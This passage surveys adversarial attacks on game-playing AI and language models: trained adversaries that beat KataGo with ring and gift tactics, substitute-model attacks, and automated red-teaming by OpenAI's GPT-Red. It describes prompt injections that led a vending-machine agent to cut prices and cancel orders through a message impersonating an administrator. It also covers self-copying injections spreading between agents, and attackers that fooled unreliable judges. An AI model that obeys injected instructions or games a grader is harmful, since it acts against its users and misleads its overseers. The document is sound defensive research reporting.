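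OpenAI's five-player system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in April 2019. The company then opened it to the public for a few days, partly to find out whether clever strategies would work on it as they had on the earlier bot. It won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). One team beat it ten times.

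Ten wins by the same team suggest that it had found a repeatable way to beat OpenAI Five, though it may just have been very good. GamesBeat counts 115 players who beat OpenAI Five, with an average rating of 6,500, roughly the level of the skilled players who had beaten the earlier bot with well-aimed spells. These wins look more like strong play than like the ring attack.

OpenAI Five's games against the public were a weak test for hidden exploits. The public played about 7,300 games in total, spread across teams that mostly didn't share what they learned. The adversary trained against KataGo needed roughly a million games to learn to capture rings reliably. GamesBeat reports that OpenAI Five generated about as much experience in 12 minutes of self-play as it gained from all its public games. Nobody has published a comparable attempt to train an adversary against OpenAI Five.

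### A pricing program on the Oslo exchange

In Norway, two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, noticed that an automated trading program on the Oslo stock exchange reacted predictably to orders in shares that few people traded. The program belonged to Timber Hill, a subsidiary of the American broker Interactive Brokers. The traders used small orders to move its prices, then traded with it at the new prices for a profit.

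A court convicted them of market manipulation in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012.

The traders were opponents in the sense used here. They affected the program's behavior only by placing orders, as any trader could, and never altered its data feed. They needed only the prices Timber Hill offered. But they found the pattern by watching the market, without training an adversary, and the weakness was in how the program set prices rather than in anything a neural network had learned.

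The word "attack" can be misleading outside research. Profiting from another participant's predictable mistakes is often ordinary business in a market, and the courts took two years to decide whether it was unlawful in this case.

### Copied image classifiers and a copied email filter

The best-known uses of a substitute model are against classifiers, which take one input and return a label or score. The attacker sends inputs to the target, records the outputs, and trains the substitute to reproduce them. Because the attacker has the substitute's weights, they can calculate which changes to an input would make the substitute fail. They then send the altered input to the target, which often makes the same mistake.

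In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked image classifiers hosted by three companies, using only the labels that the classifiers returned. MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 84% of the altered images, Amazon's 96% and Google's 89%. The researchers had trained these classifiers for the experiment using the companies' services, so the attack reached commercial technology but not a product that other people relied on.

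In 2019, Will Pearce and Nick Landers found that an email filter in everyday use, made by the security company Proofpoint, included its scores in the headers of the emails it processed. By collecting enough of these scores, they could train a copy of the filter and study which features of a message improved its score. According to the problem's entry in the public vulnerability database, CVE-2019-20634, an attacker could use such a copy to write malicious emails that the filter would rate more favorably.

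In both cases, the attacker prepares a single input. Neither is an adversarial policy, because there is no continuing interaction in which one side's actions change what the other does next. Papernot and colleagues' images are ordinary adversarial examples. The email case is less clear-cut, because a sender can write anything and so can change the system's input without breaking into it.

A substitute, meaning a model trained to imitate the victim, could also help to train an adversarial policy. In simulated robot games, Wu and colleagues found that using an imitation worked about as well as having the victim's real network. But their attacker could still play against the real victim throughout training. An attacker who had only a fixed set of recorded games would face a harder problem, because a copy is reliable only in situations similar to those in the records.

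This could go wrong with large rings, which are so rare that records of a closed Go program would contain very few examples of how it handles them. A copy trained on those records might misjudge rings only because it had seen so few, so the attacker could not tell from the copy whether the original made the same mistake. An open program like KataGo, which learned by a similar method, may be a better practice opponent than a copy.

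### The record so far

The table separates opponents, which act in a shared game or market, from altered inputs. Only the Go cases began with a trained adversarial policy.

| Target | Kind of attack | What the attacker saw | Trained or found by hand | What the attacker gained | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo | Opponent | Moves | Trained against KataGo | 6.1% and 3.5% of games | No later networks, as the tests used each program's final one |
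| KataGo bots, FineArt and other Go programs | Opponent | Moves | Learned by people from a trained adversary's games | 14 of 15 games against a top public bot, and a win after giving it nine stones | KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training in December 2022 |
| OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot (2017) | Opponent | The bot's play | Found by hand | Wins by three methods | OpenAI trained against Pajkatt's earlier item choice and turned to the five-player game |
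| OpenAI Five (2019) | Opponent | The bots' play | By hand, possibly just strong play | 42 wins in 7,257 games | OpenAI planned to study the games |
| Timber Hill's pricing program | Opponent | Prices | Found by hand | Trading profits | Conviction in 2010, acquittal in 2012 |
| Image classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google | Altered inputs | Labels | Trained on a copy | 84% to 96% of altered images misclassified | The researchers published the method |
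| Proofpoint's email filter | Altered inputs | Scores in email headers | Trained on a copy | Knowledge of how to get better scores | A public vulnerability entry |

No malicious use of a trained adversarial policy appears to be on record. Researchers trained the adversaries in the Go cases. The Norwegian traders made money, but they traded by hand and broke no law.

This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Anyone who profits from such an attack has good reason to keep it secret, and the victim's operator may not recognise it, because each of the adversary's moves is legal. A Go server would record only a strange loss, and a trading firm only an unprofitable day.

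## Retraining the victim on attacks, and changing its network

In *adversarial training*, researchers train the victim against an adversary until the victim stops losing to it. In Gleave and colleagues' robot games, this protected victims only from the adversaries they had trained against.

KataGo allows a better test of this defence, because its network is superhuman and its developers have retrained it against several attacks in turn.

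### Ring positions in KataGo's training

Because rings were rare in self-play, David Wu began adding them to KataGo's training in December 2022. He had 0.08% of self-play games start from handwritten positions in which the ring attack was already under way. KataGo then played both sides to the end and learned from the result. The project had already used this method, and it starts about 14% of its self-play games from unusual positions.

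Players online kept finding other ring positions that fooled KataGo. Wu added those too, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps, but the adversary eventually stopped winning.

Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against a KataGo network from May 2023 that had been trained on rings for five months. After another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute used for the original attack, the adversary recovered to a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits. The project page *Adversarial policies in Go* contrasts this result with the passing trick, which a single rule had stopped. No comparably simple rule exists for rings, because the program has to evaluate whether each one is in danger.

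### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues followed this up with the most thorough test of defences in Go, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2025. They examined KataGo's training on hand-made positions, a longer series of attacks and defences, and a different type of network. Every Go program loses to a sufficiently strong opponent, so they first proposed three definitions of a successful defence.

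A system is *human-robust* if it never makes a disastrous mistake that a person would have avoided. Tseng and colleagues define this by imagining an all-knowing observer who can hand some of the system's decisions to a human of ordinary skill. The system fails if there are moments when that human, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer picks these moments because people shouldn't have to guess when a superhuman program is about to go wrong. The word "intentionally" excludes habits that help only by luck. Some beginners, for example, rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but can remove the stones an adversary needs.

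*Training-compute robustness* is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins at least a fraction 1 − p of its games against the victim, for a chosen p, while using no more computation per move than the victim. At p = 0.5, the adversary has to win at least half its games. This can't take more computation than training the victim did, because an equally good copy of the victim would also win half. It therefore makes sense to report theamount as a fraction of the computation used to train the victim. A successful attack sets only an upper limit on this kind of robustness, since someone may later find an attack that needs less computation.

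*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the victim's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with its improvement against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If the victim needs much more extra search to overcome the adversary than to overcome the copy, it is bad at correcting the mistakes the adversary exploits.

### New attacks on the retrained KataGo

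By December 2023, KataGo had been training on ring positions for a year. Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries against that month's strongest network. They started the first from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to capture rings, to encourage a different attack.

In the "gift" attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones for nothing. KataGo would need to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids that move. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that the exchange brings one of its dead groups back to life. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the number KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level.

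The mistake is hard to explain because KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives a marker on every move that superko forbids. The gift also wouldn't have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal. But the blind spot is only two or three moves deep, and the attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

After the team reported the attack, David Wu checked older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, so training on rings hadn't created this weakness. It had probably been there all along, while adversaries relied on rings.

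The second adversary started training from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network, and still captured rings. It won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Unlike the original adversary, it built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had stopped many other shapes from working, so the adversary had to specialise.

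In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had dropped from 91% to 0% over 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring adversary's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. The response to the ring positions was also faster than it had been the first time.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary against the May 2024 network, again continuing from the 2023 one. After only 293 more GPU-days, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its rings are longer and larger than the original ones. At 65,536 visits, it also beat the older December network 35% of the time, compared with 27% for the adversary trained on that network. The latest training had therefore not introduced the weakness to larger rings. Pelrine, the Go expert on both teams, was able to use the strategy himself.

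### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers devote well under 1% of its training games to rings, because they mainly want a strong program. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength for robustness. They started with the original adversary and the KataGo network it had beaten. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go.

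With 256 visits, each victim was soon winning more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. It could also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, since its training data still included games against them. But the victims rarely won every game, even though their opponents gave up most of the board.

In the first of two tests of the final victim, the team trained the latest adversary against it once more. The adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Like all its predecessors, it captured rings. The attack changed from round to round mostly in the group inside the ring, which was sometimes very large, sometimes tiny, and sometimes involved in a *ko*, where the players take turns recapturing a single stone. A person who can beat one version of the adversary can almost certainly beat the others, but the victims had to learn to defend against each one nearly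 from scratch.

An outside attacker wouldn't have had the intermediate victims to practise on, so for the second test the team trained a new adversary directly against the final victim, starting from the same early version that had led to the gift attack. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits.

The fresh adversary also learned to capture rings, although it started without that skill. It leads the victim to build a long ring held together partly by *bamboo joints*, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. This connection is normally safe, because if the opponent plays on one point of the gap, the player takes the other. The adversary also leaves many of its own stones one move away from capture. When it threatens a joint, the victim should capture some of those stones, but it makes the usual connecting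 move instead, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

These adversaries examined 600 positions per move, slightly more than the victim's 512, but their wins didn't depend on looking further ahead. The gift adversary and two fresh adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of their games when they examined only 64 positions per move.

The victim did much better with more search. The fresh adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and its training had stopped making progress. Another new adversary, which started from the fully trained original and oddly passes on its first few turns, won 91% of games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096.

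This protects against the two adversaries, but it may not hold against others. The original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo at high visits. The adversary from the ninth round never trained against more than 512 visits either, but it won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. How well an adversary performs against extra search seems to depend a lot on where its training happened to start and which variant it found first.

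The nine rounds also made the victim somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network beat the retrained one in 66% of games, although both are clearly superhuman.

### Replacing the convolutional network

Instead of adding training examples, a developer can change the network's architecture. David Wu's explanation of the ring mistake relied on how a convolutional network passes information from point to point. He had already given KataGo a simple way to combine information from the whole board within a single layer, but this method can't weight other points differently for each point.

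In every layer of a *transformer*, each part of the board can use information directly from any other part, and the network learns which parts matter. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a *vision transformer*, a version designed for images, and trained it entirely on its own games. They estimate that it plays about as well as the best humans at 32,768 visits and better than them at 65,536. It reached ninth place on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals.

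After further training against the transformer, the original ring adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Without that training, it won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, similar to its results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

To test whether a 16-layer transformer is too shallow to analyse a whole board, the team built a ring position by hand on an 11-by-11 board, where there is much less to keep track of. The program misjudged that position too, which suggests that depth wasn't the problem. The adversary also beat a small convolutional network that the team had trained the same way for comparison, so it wasn't relying on a quirk of transformers.

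Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and grew more vulnerable as they got stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust at a given strength. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes either from learning by self-play or from deep learning in general, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would avoid it.

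### How much the defences helped

The table compares the attacks. The compute column gives the compute used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train its victim.

| Victim | Adversary | Compute | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before ring training | Original ring adversary | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
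| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
| Victim after nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 26% | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 |
| Victim after nine rounds | Fresh ring adversary | 5% | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
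| Vision transformer | Ring | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

None of the defences comes close to making a program human-robust. An amateur can escape almost all of these attacks. Against the main ring attacks, the player only has to capture the adversary's group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. This is feasible because the group has few liberties and no way out. Against the gift attack, the player only has to keep the two stones.

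Searching more did make the defended programs harder to beat. Even against the best new adversaries, retrained victims at 65,536 visits did better than the undefended KataGo, using about 150 times as much search, had done against the original adversary. The defences still fall short by the third definition, because the victims needed more extra search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat copies of themselves.

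The results on cost are mixed. Measured in GPU-days, the ring adversaries that work at high visits became more expensive, rising from 2,223 for the original to 3,671 for the one that beat the May 2024 network and 7,337 for the one from the ninth round. But KataGo's own training had also gone on, so the attacker's share of the victim's cost hardly changed except after the nine rounds. (Tseng and colleagues put the original attack at 10%, below the 14% that Wang and colleagues gave, because they estimate a higher cost for KataGo.)

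The totals also overstate the compute needed by someone who already has an earlier adversary. Updating the 2023 adversary to beat the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train that network. KataGo's retraining therefore hinders attackers who start from scratch more than those who already have an earlier adversary.

The transformer's row is an exception. Training its adversary took almost five times as much compute as training the victim, mainly because the victim had so little training. The experiment is good evidence that changing the network doesn't remove the weakness, but it provides little evidence about how much compute an attacker would need to exploit a transformer trained for as long as KataGo.

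### Why finding attacks was the bottleneck

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. The victim's task is easier because its opponent repeatedly uses one strategy, and every loss reveals the same mistake. The adversary has to find a strategy without examples to learn from, and its training games require more computation as the victim searches more. Training an adversary to beat the nine-round victim at 1,024 visits rather than 256 took slightly more than four times as much computation.

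The 18-to-1 ratio favors the defender against an attacker who only reuses old attacks. But a developer who wants to be ready for new attacks has to find them first, which means training adversaries as well as the victim. Nearly 95% of the computation in the nine rounds went into producing attacks to train the victim on.

In three of the nine rounds, the team stopped training the adversary while it was still weak against victims that searched only 16 positions, so the next victim had little to learn from. If finding an attack had taken no more compute than defending against one, the same total compute would have been enough for about 86 rounds.

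Because each known attack is easy to stop, Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on enough of them. They suggest developing faster ways to find varied attacks, and also training methods that generalise better so that a network trained on a few kinds of ring can handle the rest.

The number of attacks needed depends on how many kinds of ring there are. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says hand-made examples have corrected the vast majority of the ring positions KataGo used to misjudge, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. For instance, players usually call an eye false if the opponent holds two of its four corner points, but in a group that loops around, two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive. The network has to combine exceptions like this with the number of liberties on each side,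 the sizes of the eyes, any kos, and sometimes a third or fourth group. Wu thinks some combination will always be missing from the examples.

His account helps reconcile the two sets of results. If KataGo now judges nearly all ring positions correctly, it should do well on rings chosen at random. But an adversary keeps playing until it finds a kind of ring that KataGo still gets wrong, then builds that kind in game after game. Training on more examples makes such rings rarer and so slower to find, but the adversary still needs to find only one kind.

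### ResTNet and KataGo's own transformers

In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternate convolutional layers, which are good at local patterns, with transformer layers that take in the whole board. They trained one such network and a purely convolutional one on a million games between strong human amateurs. They tested both networks on 24 positions from the original attack, each with a ring already on the board, playing each position 30 times against the original adversary.

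The attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The mixed network also predicted more accurately who would end up owning each point, and it recognised ladders correctly 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the convolutional network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a later paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, gives the same attack figures and reports that the mixed design also makes programs stronger at Go and Hex.

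This is better evidence that architecture matters than the vision transformer provides, because the two networks learned from the same games. But the adversary was fixed and had trained against KataGo, and a fixed adversary is easier to stop than a new one trained against the defended network. The gift adversary's win rate against KataGo fell from 91% to 0% with no change to KataGo's architecture. Also, neither network had learned by self-play, which is one of the two causes that Tseng and colleagues suspect. Testing whether the mixed design is robust would require training a new adversary against it.

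The same question now applies to KataGo itself. On 29 July 2026, KataGo released its first official version that supports transformers, and the project described them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. The first transformers joined its main training run on 25 August, and by November the highest-rated network in that run was a transformer.

There appears to be no published test of these networks against newly trained adversaries. Their ratings can't substitute for one, because they come from games between KataGo networks, none of which plays like an adversary. The vision transformer's losses give reason to expect that the new networks are vulnerable too, but it had never trained on ring positions. KataGo's main run has included them since 2022, and work on its blind spots continued through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. The new networks may therefore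 be the first strong ones to combine a transformer with years of training on ring positions.

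## Language models trained to attack other language models

A language model can be attacked in the same way as KataGo. The adversary is usually another language model, which acts by writing text and earns a reward when a judge decides that the victim has failed.

In the Markov game described earlier, the state s becomes everything the victim can read, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any files or web pages it has opened. The adversary's action a adds text, and the victim's action b is a reply or a step such as sending an email. If the victim is frozen, an attacker can learn from sampled play against it, as in Go.

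Researchers mostly study two kinds of failure. A *jailbreak* gets a model to provide help that its developer trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is text placed in a model's input to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. In a *direct* injection, the attacker is the user and types the text. In an *indirect* injection, the attacker hides the text in something the model reads during a task for someone else, such as an email or a web page.

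Indirect injection is the closest match to the adversarial policies in robot games and Go. Like the trader who places real orders on an exchange, the attacker needs no special power over the victim's input, because anyone can send an email or publish a web page. The victim is usually an *agent*, a model that can use tools such as a browser or a file system, so its mistakes can do more damage than a bad answer.

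### Rules, scores and judges

Text attacks have no rules like those of Go, which determine which moves are legal and who won. Researchers therefore have to decide what the attacker may change, then check that it changed nothing else. Otherwise, an attacker training in a simulation might earn its reward by rewriting the user's own request, which a real attacker couldn't do.

Scoring is harder still. A program can check whether an agent sent a file to the wrong address, but deciding whether an answer would help someone cause harm requires judgement, and researchers often leave that to another language model with a list of criteria.

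The game also isn't zero-sum, because the victim can fail without the attacker winning. An agent that ignored every email would be immune to injections in emails, but it couldn't do tasks that require reading them. Developers therefore have to reward the victim for finishing the user's task as well as for resisting the attack.

An attacker trained against an unreliable judge may learn to fool the judge instead of the victim. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its attackers often exploited ambiguous instructions. The victim did something reasonable, but the program checking its answer recorded a violation. Similarly, a robot adversary in Sumo Ants avoided defeat by exploiting the rule on draws.

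*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of three models from the AI company Anthropic, had five other models re-examine every apparent success to reduce such errors. A success counted only if at least four of the five agreed. This should remove many false alarms, but not mistakes that the judges share.

### From test questions to trained attackers

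*Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one language model write test questions for another and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. According to Wallace and colleagues, the early automated attackers either followed a prompt without any training or trained on narrow goals in a few settings. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) introduced two papers on the company's methods, one of them on automated attacks.

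Fixed collections of attacks proved to be a poor test of a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested published defences and found that attackers who adapted to each one could get past most of them.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent, which views web pages and clicks on the user's behalf. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that the company thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved.

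By November 2026, automated attackers and adversarial training were commonly combined in both industry and research, according to *PIPETTE* (2026). Reinforcement learning is popular for training these attackers because it produces one attacker that can handle many tasks, so researchers don't have to search for a new text each time. These attackers tend to repeat themselves. Recent methods push them to vary their wording, but differently worded attacks can still rely on the same trick.

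### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, its strongest trained attacker at the time. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model. OpenAI trained it with roughly as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a production model, which made this the largest published reinforcement learning run devoted to safety.

This cost isn't directly comparable with that of the KataGo adversary, which started from random weights. Reinforcement learning is only one stage in training a language model, and GPT-Red inherited everything that GPT-5.5 had already learned.

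Each round of training starts with an ordinary task for an agent, such as researching a question on the web. The training system chooses a victim, a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and a goal, such as getting the agent to send out simulated private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the victim, revises it and submits a final version. The victim then encounters this version partway through its task and continues working. The reward depends only on the final version, and is zero if automatic checks find that it broke the rules.

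GPT-Red can normally change only one tool result or a small set of unimportant files. It usually receives the user's latest message and the original content where its text will go. It can also query the victim a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes receives everything the victim did in response, and often the probabilities the victim assigned to each output token.

Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, which fits NIST's definition. However, the output probabilities make it closer to what Wang and colleagues called gray-box access in their attack on KataGo. An outside attacker would rarely see a full record of a commercial agent's actions.

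GPT-Red can use the queries to adapt to a victim within a single attack, without changing its own weights. Wallace and colleagues measured the benefit of this adaptation using an attacker with no special training. The attacker succeeded more often when it could revise its text after each response than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap widened with more queries.

GPT-Red is therefore not quite an adversarial policy in the sense used for Go. It learned how to look for weaknesses, including in models it had not encountered in training, whereas the KataGo adversary learned the weakness of one opponent and lost to beginners.

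### Training against many defenders

GPT-Red trained against a population of defenders that learned at the same time, whereas the KataGo adversary trained against frozen victims. The defenders earned rewards for resisting GPT-Red's attacks and finishing their tasks. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered when the attacker found a new one. Simple attacks appeared early in training, and more complex ones appeared only later.

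Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker wasn't forgetting old skills. The defender also became more robust than defenders trained against attackers with fixed weights, even when those attackers could query the defender and revise their texts.

Wallace and colleagues also tried training the attacker alone. These attackers did better against the defender they had trained against and worse against others, and were more likely to settle on a single kind of attack. They give no figures for this comparison, but the result fits what we would expect of a best response, which has to do well against only one opponent. The passing adversary in Go became similarly specialized.

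In early experiments, attackers often settled on a narrow range of strategies even when they trained against a single defender that was also learning. Adding more defenders helped, especially if each was robust to different attacks, because no single strategy worked on all of them. In one test, an attacker trained against nine frozen defenders learned which attacks suited which defender, and the attacks it found for one often failed on the other eight.

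### GPT-Red against human testers

OpenAI compared how well GPT-Red and human testers could attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios from a public prompt injection competition held in late 2025. These scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the competition scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

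Part of this advantage comes from practising on the victim. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without querying the victim. It did much better when it could query the victim, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, since people may come up with kinds of attack or scenario that it never would.

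A second test used ten tasks in which the attacker had to get a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini to leak data. GPT-5.5 had the same tools as GPT-Red, including the ability to carry lessons from one task to the next. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. This is a cleaner measure of what the training added, although ten tasks and three runs per attacker is a small sample.

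### The office vending machine

GPT-Red also attacked Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers over Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products.

OpenAI gave GPT-Red three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest the system allows;
- get Vendy to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50;
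- cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation that closely matched it. It could send messages to the simulated agent and see which tools the agent then used. After many attempts in the simulation, it attacked the real Vendy and achieved all three goals by impersonating a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and said that tests of new safeguards were under way.

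This is direct transfer, like using the KataGo adversary against Leela Zero, except that GPT-Red practised on a near copy of its target. An outsider would first have to build such a simulation and would probably get some details of the system wrong.

The experiment shows that a trained attacker's success can carry over from a simulation to a working product. One small business agent is too little evidence to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere.

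### Training GPT-5.6 on the attacks

OpenAI's main purpose was defence, so it used GPT-Red to generate attacks while training GPT-5.6, its next production model. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had contributed to earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement.

To make the test demanding, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. They also left some sets of tasks and everything involving coding agents out of training. On these held-out attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the category.

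In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked a series of OpenAI models in the competition scenarios and was allowed to query them. Its success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. This figure is an average over attempts, whereas the 84% against GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack. Comparing the two therefore exaggerates the improvement. An attacker that succeeds on 4% of its attempts may still break many more than 4% of the scenarios if it can keep trying.

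Resistance to direct injections also rose greatly, from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6 on one class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red had discovered. When the researchers replayed the attacks that people had written for the competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The automatic judge had recorded one success, but a human check found that this was a mistake.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests. This matters because a model that has fewer abilities or refuses more requests is easier to protect.

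The main weakness of this evidence is that OpenAI built the attacker, the victim and most of the tests. The competition scenarios came from outside, but OpenAI ran its own version of them. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse, so other researchers can't repeat the attacks. The tests favored the attacker in one respect, because they left out the extra safeguards that a real product has.

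GPT-Red was also trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on injections in text, so the results cover those areas less well. This may explain why the improvement was uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers versions of the model released in ChatGPT that August, found them about as easy to jailbreak over a conversation as their recent predecessors.

In Go, training KataGo on known attacks stopped those attacks, but researchers then trained new adversaries that beat it again. The published tests of GPT-5.6 don't include training new adversaries against it, since GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5.

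### Failure rates in system cards

Developers now report resistance to prompt injection in *system cards*, the safety documents they publish with new models. The table shows the share of GPT-Red's attacks that succeeded against three OpenAI models. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, those for GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Sol from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

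| Model | Figures published | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | 0.01% | 2.87% |

Indirect attacks succeed more often than direct ones against all three models, and they matter most for an agent that reads other people's emails and web pages. Their success rate is about 18 times lower against Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol improved much less, so another model in the same generation may not offer the same protection.

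TechRepublic points out that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. They also don't measure how an attacker does over a long series of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 0.21% success rate would have a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and an even chance after about 330. At 3.77%, an even chance would take about 18 attempts.

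Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, eight would have been enough to reach that level. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some situations and almost never in others.

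Safeguards around the model reduced the figure at 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards. A single failure rate for a model is therefore not enough for an operator, who also needs to know what the agent is doing and how often an attacker can try.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreak attackers that converse with the model and adapt to its answers. It reports results by number of attempts. When an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI found that Astra did better than earlier models. It had kept these attackers out of Astra's training, so the result is better evidence of general robustness than a test with attacks used in training.

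Large budgets also require a more reliable judge. In its August update for GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that the model and the grader both have to be robust in every attempt, so the results become less stable as the budget grows. If a judge wrongly reports a failure once in every 1,000 attempts, a model that never fails would still appear to fail about 18% of tests that allow 200 attempts each.

Tests with known attacks are no longer informative for the strongest models. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored perfectly on an older OpenAI test of prompt injections arriving through connected services, and OpenAI dropped that test for GPT-6. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found that attacks that only disguised a harmful request in a fixed way almost never worked against Anthropic's models. Most of the successes came from attackers that adapted to the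 model's replies.

Some tests come from outside the developers. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks, runs a prompt injection benchmark on which Claude Mythos 5 had the best result as of June 2026, according to Anthropic. In another system card, Anthropic includes a live bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses, alongside its tests with adaptive attackers. Such checks reduce dependence on a developer's own attacker, but the developer still chooses which results to publish.

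A failure rate per attempt also treats each attack as a separate event, so it misses how one attack can spread between agents. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in simulations, GPT-Red found injections that led agents to copy the injected text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI compared this to a computer worm. It saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models to resist these injections.

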